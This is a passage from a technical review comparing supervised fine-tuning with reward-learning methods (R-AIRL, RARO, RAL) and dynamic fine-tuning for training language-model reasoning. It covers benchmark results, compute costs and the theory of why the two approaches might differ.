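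Cai and colleagues discarded DeepMath's reasoning traces for every baseline. This keeps the data equal, but the results don't show whether someone who has the traces should use SFT or RARO.

RAL's multiplication result is the most lopsided. Bou and colleagues tested the SFT model with reasoning turned off, so a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to write an eight-digit product directly, even though the first digit can depend on carries from every later column. The model got about 4 of 800 questions right. This shows that a small model can't multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but it is little evidence about whether SFT can teach multiplication. A short program could generate the steps of long multiplication as SFT training data, although the model would then no longer be learning from answers alone.

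Partial credit for wrong solutions that parse inflates the SFT score on Countdown-Code. If every failure parsed, the SFT model's average of 44.9% would mean it solved about 31% of the puzzles, compared with about 85% for RAL.

SFT did best on SMILES-to-formula without any reasoning. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less on this task. Each symbol in the string adds a few atoms to the total, and an 8-billion-parameter model can apparently add them up in one pass. Writing out the count may hurt, since each extra token is another chance for error. The policy trained with a true verifier also reasoned before answering and reached only 67.9%.

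Neither paper includes a baseline that uses SFT on the policy's own successful reasoning. One could sample several traces per question from the policy, keep those whose answers match the expert's, and train on them with SFT. This would require neither expert traces nor a discriminator, but it would only work where answers are short enough to match. RARO's rationalisation baseline comes closest, but there the model explains an answer it has already been given.

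The writing tasks are fairer to SFT because the poem or abstract is the entire output, so SFT trains on everything the reader will judge. On poetry, SFT raised the score GPT-5 gave the 7-billion-parameter model from 54.0 to 65.4, and RARO raised it to 77.3. On grant abstracts, SFT left the fooling rate at about 4%, no better than before training. A judge can identify a generated abstract from one odd sentence, and a model that samples several hundred tokens has many chances to write one. However, this test suits an adversarial method like RAL, which trains for something close to the fooling rate, though with different judges.

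### SFT on full expert traces

R-AIRL is the only one of the three whose learned reward was compared with SFT on complete expert reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine settings, comparing the best of three reward granularities in each setting with a single SFT result. The sparse reward alone also beat SFT in seven settings, so choosing the best granularity did not change the count. The interval reward beat SFT in six and the dense reward in four.

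R-AIRL's advantage over SFT comes from one dataset, GSM8K, where the sparse reward beat SFT by 13.8 to 15.7 points. In the other six settings, the difference ranged from −3.9 to +1.7 points and averaged −0.1. Each score has a confidence interval of about two points, so the only clear difference among those six is the 3.9-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro.

GSM8K is also the only one of the three datasets with human-written demonstrations. These solutions are brief, while an instruction-tuned model usually explains its arithmetic at length. SFT may have hurt performance by replacing a detailed style that worked with a terser one. Language models wrote the traces for MMLU-Pro and MedReason, so SFT would have changed the model's style less there. The datasets also differ in subject, so this explanation is only plausible.

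Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists a GSM8K score of 91.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Fanconi and colleagues started from. The model scored 70.1% after SFT, 85.8% after R-AIRL, and 89.0% after training with a reward based on whether the answer was correct, all below the published figure.

The test conditions probably account for some of this shortfall. Fanconi and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and required a particular answer format. This might explain a gap of a few points, but hardly the 21.5 points between the published score and SFT's. Most likely, SFT made the model worse and R-AIRL left its performance roughly unchanged. Testing the original model under the same conditions would settle the question.

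SFT and the sparse reward led to similar scores on harder problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 3.45% after SFT and 3.43% with the sparse reward, and on AIME 2025 it scored 3.12% and 3.82%. Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth on these tests.

SFT also looks better when the model can answer more than once. The next table compares a majority vote over 16 samples from the SFT model with the sample that R-AIRL's learned reward scored highest among 16 from its sparse-reward policy.

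| Dataset | Policy | SFT, majority vote | R-AIRL, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 85.7 | 88.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 85.3 | 93.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 42.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 61.6 | 62.1 |

With voting, SFT still trails R-AIRL on GSM8K, but on MMLU-Pro it clearly wins two comparisons and roughly ties the third. Fanconi and colleagues reported voting results only for the SFT models, and R-AIRL's policies might also gain from voting.

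### Two routes to the same likelihood

In theory, there should be no gap between the two approaches under ideal conditions. RARO's derivation starts from the same aim as SFT, which is to make the expert's answers as likely as possible. SFT adjusts the policy directly, while RARO adjusts a reward r whose best policy is π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, as derived earlier.

Any policy π that produces only outputs the reference model can produce can be written as π_ref · exp(r/β), with r = β · log(π/π_ref). If the reward model can represent all of these rewards, supervised fine-tuning and reward learning choose from the same policies using the same data and criterion, so they choose the same policy.

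Suppose 8 of 10 demonstrations give answer A and 2 give answer B. SFT sets the probability of A to 0.8. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, learning a reward makes r(A) − r(B) equal to β · log 4, and the resulting policy also gives A a probability of 0.8.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) makes a general argument about learning from human preferences that also applies to demonstrations. Everything a reward model learns about the task comes from the training data, so learning a reward model first can lose information but not add any. Sampling from the policy afterwards can't add any either. On this view, SFT should do at least as well as two-stage training, and the latter's success needs explaining.

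The explanation they found best supported is a gap between generating and verifying. On some problems, a rule that recognises a good answer (a checker) is much simpler than a rule that produces one (a solver). The number of examples needed to learn a rule grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there are 2¹⁰ possible checkers and 2¹⁰⁰ possible solvers, learning the checker takes about a tenth as many examples as learning the solver. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for one of the checkers.

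The results partly fit this explanation. Countdown expressions are much easier to check than to find, and learned rewards beat SFT on them in both RARO and RAL. SFT won on molecular formulas, where checking an answer means counting the atoms again, which is the same work as producing it. DeepMath fits less well, because checking is often as hard as solving, yet RARO led SFT by 15.2 points at 7 billion parameters.

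Answer-only data break the equivalence in a different way. SFT can't optimise an answer's probability summed over chains of thought, so in practice it trains the model to answer without reasoning. The two methods then choose from different sets of policies, and a model that can reason has an advantage on mathematics. This would explain the gap over SFT in DeepMath, and why R-AIRL, whose SFT baseline is trained on full traces, shows almost no gap outside GSM8K.

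A judge may also use knowledge that isn't in the demonstrations. For example, RARO's critic can use any mathematics it has already learned. The argument about lost information rests on the assumption that the reward model learns only from the data, so it doesn't cover this case.

Training on the policy's own output can also help it recover from mistakes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of a 100-step solution of drifting into a situation the demonstrations don't cover. It spends about 37 steps off course on average if it never recovers, but about five if it learns to recover within five steps. Correct solutions give SFT few examples of recovery to learn from. The Countdown demonstrations contain no failed attempts, yet RARO's policy learned to search by trial and error and the SFT model didn't. The R-AIRL results are weaker evidence for this benefit, since training on its own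 output gave the policy no clear advantage on MMLU-Pro or MedReason.

### What the extra training costs

The expected gain has to be weighed against much more training computation. R-AIRL updates its discriminator 250 times during warm-up, then three times for each of 400 policy updates. SFT has no discriminator, so it needs none of these 1,450 updates. Fanconi and colleagues fitted each run on one GPU by compressing the models and training only small added matrices (LoRA).

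Cai and colleagues trained every SFT model on 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They used 16 for RARO at the two smaller model sizes and 32 at the largest. The full compute ratio also depends on how long each run took.

RAL's compute use is easier to estimate. The totals below are the number of sampled answers, calculated as questions per step times eight answers per question times the number of steps. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

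| Task | Policy | Best judge | Training questions | Answers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6 | 4 | 20,000 | 3.1 million |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7 | 32 | 15,000 | 5.1 million |
| SMILES-to-formula | 8 | 32 | 17,938 | 7.7 million |

On SMILES-to-formula, RAL's policy wrote about 430 answers for every question in the dataset, each with a chain of thought, and a judge four times its size scored every correctly formatted answer. The policy took 15,000 updates. SFT on the same task processes about 2,250 short answers per update, so one pass through the data takes about eight updates. RAL still scored 12.9 points lower than SFT. For grant abstracts, the judge had 235 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the policy. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that large judges increase the computation needed for training, and suggest that better initialisation or more efficient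 judges might reduce it.

An adversarial method also has more ways to fail. R-AIRL's worst policy on GSM8K, trained with the dense reward, finished 31.7 points below SFT. SFT has no second model to keep in balance, so its training target stays fixed. It can still overfit, but the loss on held-out demonstrations can reveal this without a verifier.

Finally, a policy that reasons uses more compute for each answer. On Countdown, RARO's policy needs hundreds of tokens to beat a model that writes one short expression.

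### A stronger form of SFT

The baselines in all three papers use the standard SFT loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed a one-line change to it called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). They first rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled its own outputs. In this form, SFT is a policy gradient with a reward of 1/π(y) for reproducing the expert's output exactly and 0 for anything else. The less likely the expert's output is under the model, the larger the reward, so one unlikely demonstration can dominate an update.

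DFT cancels this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability p for that token:

L = −Σₜ sg(pₜ) · log pₜ

Here sg (stop gradient) means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. The effect is clearest in the push that each loss gives to the logit of the expert's token:

| Probability of the expert's token | SFT push, 1 − p | DFT push, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
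| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The SFT and DFT losses treat likely tokens almost identically. They differ on tokens the model would almost never write, where SFT makes its largest updates and DFT hardly changes the probabilities. Such a token could as easily be an expert's unusual phrasing as a key step.

This change also means that DFT no longer maximizes likelihood. Suppose the expert writes one token 80% of the time and another 20%. SFT stops when the model matches these frequencies. If p is the model's probability of writing the first token, DFT's average push on that token's logit is 0.8 · p(1 − p) − 0.2 · p(1 − p) = 0.6 · p(1 − p). This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so DFT moves the model towards always writing the expert's most common choice. This should raise accuracy when that choice is right, but it will also remove correct alternatives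 that the expert uses less often.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
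| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT beat SFT for every model. For the two Qwen models the gain was about 13.5 points, similar to R-AIRL's lead over SFT on GSM8K. On AIME 2024, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. Wu and colleagues also report that DFT with reward information matched or beat GRPO and PPO on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

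The accuracy evaluation probably favours DFT because it samples at a temperature of 1.0, where a sharpened model makes fewer random slips. A comparison that always takes the most likely token, or a majority vote over the SFT model's samples, would show how much of the gain comes from sharpening.

Wu and colleagues released DFT in August 2025, before the first version of R-AIRL, RARO or RAL, but none of the three used it as a baseline. The comparison would matter most for R-AIRL, because DFT could train on the same expert traces with about as much compute as SFT. On GSM8K, DFT would put little weight on wording to which the instruction-tuned model gives low probability, so it might avoid much of the damage that SFT seems to have done. The comparison would matter less for RARO and RAL, because a model trained with DFT on bare answers would still learn to answer without reasoning.
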